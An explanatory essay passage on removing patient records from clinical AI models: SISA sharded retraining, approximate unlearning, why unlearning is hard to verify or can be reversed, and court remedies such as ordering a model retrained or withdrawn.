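Clinical AI models are fairly easy to retrain. A logistic regression takes seconds, and Stibbe and colleagues' model of patient histories took four days. A vendor that used patient records only to fine-tune a general-purpose language model can go back to the original model and redo the fine-tuning. The steps after retraining may cost more, because the retrained model is a new version that somebody has to validate and a regulator may have to review.

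Retraining requires the developer to know which records to remove and to still have access to the rest. A developer that trained in a secure environment may have lost that access because its permit has expired.

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the computation with a method called SISA. The developer prepares for deletion in advance:

1. Divide the patients into groups, called shards, with each patient in only one.
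2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When a patient withdraws, retrain only the model for that patient's shard.

The developer can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them one at a time and storing a copy of the weights before each addition. With four equal slices, the four stages of training use 1, 2, 3 and 4 slices of data, or 10 units of work in total. If the withdrawn record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only 4 units, and if it is in the first, all 10. The average is 7.5 units, a saving of a quarter, and with many slices the saving approaches a third.

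In the paper's tests, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast on a much larger image collection.

The benefit shrinks as more patients withdraw. If *K* patients chosen at random withdraw from a dataset with *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

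With 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining one shard, or 5% of the data. Five withdrawals affect 4.5 shards on average, and 100 affect almost all of them. For clinical data, giving each hospital its own shard would make more sense, because the developer would lose only one model when a hospital's agreement ends. But each model would learn from only one hospital's patients, and a rare disease might appear in a shard once or not at all. Few developers of large language models could accept training 20 smaller models instead of one large one.

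### Approximate unlearning

Developers who don't want to retrain can try to adjust the finished model. A common method runs training backwards on the unwanted records, so that each step raises the model's error on them:

new weights = old weights + η × g_forget − η × g_keep

Here g_forget is the average gradient on the records to remove, g_keep is the average gradient on a sample of the remaining records, and η is the step size. The last term is meant to stop the model from getting worse for everyone else.

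Researchers have shown how to remove a record's influence from simple models such as logistic regression, with a mathematical guarantee that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without the record. The usual adjustments to large neural networks have no such guarantee, so developers have to measure whether the adjustments worked.

### Can anyone verify that a model has forgotten?

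The standard check is a membership inference test, run before and after removal. If the test can no longer distinguish the removed records from held-out ones, the developer considers the removal successful. But Sun and colleagues showed in 2026 that a record can still influence a model even when such a test fails to detect it.

How effective unlearning appears also depends on the test. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a version of LiRA adapted to each record and found that the usual weaker tests had overstated how well unlearning worked. Some methods protected some of the removed records at the expense of others. Unlearning could also make the records that stayed in the training data easier to detect, so honouring one patient's withdrawal may expose another patient.

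Removed information can also come back. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models after unlearning and found that, with methods designed to keep the model useful, about 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed remained. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware, the share rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights. A hospital that compresses a vendor's model to run it on its own computers could therefore undo the vendor's unlearning without knowing it.

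Further training can also restore removed knowledge. In another 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues did this by briefly training models on a small amount of loosely related text, which they called benign relearning. Vendors regularly retrain clinical models on new medical text, which could have the same effect.

Evidence from medical models is recent and mixed. *Forget-MI* (Hardan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for removing patient records from models that combine medical images with text. The method lowered the success of a membership test by 0.202 and the model's AUROC on the removed records by 0.221, while accuracy on other patients held up. The drop in AUROC may not be an advantage, because a model that had never been trained on a patient's X-ray would usually still read it correctly. A model that does unusually badly on the removed patients therefore does not behave as if it had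 never seen their records. Its errors may reveal who withdrew, and could give those patients a worse reading on their next visit.

*MedForget* (2025) tests whether a model can forget data from a whole hospital, one patient or a single examination. All four unlearning methods it covers struggled to remove the information without making the model worse at diagnosis. By adding more and more context to their prompts, the researchers could recover details after small units such as one examination had been removed, but this worked much less well after the removal of larger units. Removal may therefore be more reliable for a hospital that ends its agreement than for a patient who opts out.

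All of these tests assume that the developer is honest. Binchi Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a developer could pass the common checks while keeping what the model had learned from the data. That fits Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that an auditor can only check the developer's procedure.

Retraining is much more useful to an auditor than approximate unlearning, because the developer can commit to a new list of records, train on it, and let a verifier re-run parts of the work. With approximate unlearning, the auditor can confirm that the developer adjusted the old model as described, but not that a record's influence has gone.

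### When a hospital relies on the model

Deleting a model punishes its developer, but it may also harm patients who had no part in the misuse. If a hospital uses a stroke detector to help read brain scans at night, an order to switch it off slows diagnosis for patients, who could include those whose records were misused.

The argument for deleting the model is that every softer remedy lets a developer profit from the records it took. If the worst outcome is a fine and a few months of retraining, a company may decide to use the records first and deal with complaints later, particularly if misuse is as hard to detect as these cases suggest. Keeping the product on sale also goes against the wishes of patients who refused to take part in it.

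A court should ask for evidence that the tool works before accepting that patients depend on it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues analysed about 38,000 hospital stays to test a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were using. Its AUROC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Withdrawing a tool like that would do patients little harm.

For a tool that does help patients, the best order is probably to retrain it by a fixed date. Hospitals already using the old model could keep it until the replacement is ready, but the developer could not sell it to new customers and would give up its earnings from the old model in the meantime. This removes most of the profit without interrupting care. The new version should be about as accurate, since retraining would remove only a few hundred patients from a large dataset.

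The balance changes if the model leaks identifiable information. A note-writing tool that inserts another patient's name and telephone number harms people every day it runs, and doctors can write their own notes until the vendor replaces it. The balance also changes if the developer can't retrain the model, either because most of the data was used unlawfully or because the developer no longer knows which records were. The regulator then has to choose between removing a useful tool and letting a company keep one it had no right to build. Hospitals can make that choice easier by requiring vendors, in the purchase contract, to support a switch to another product.
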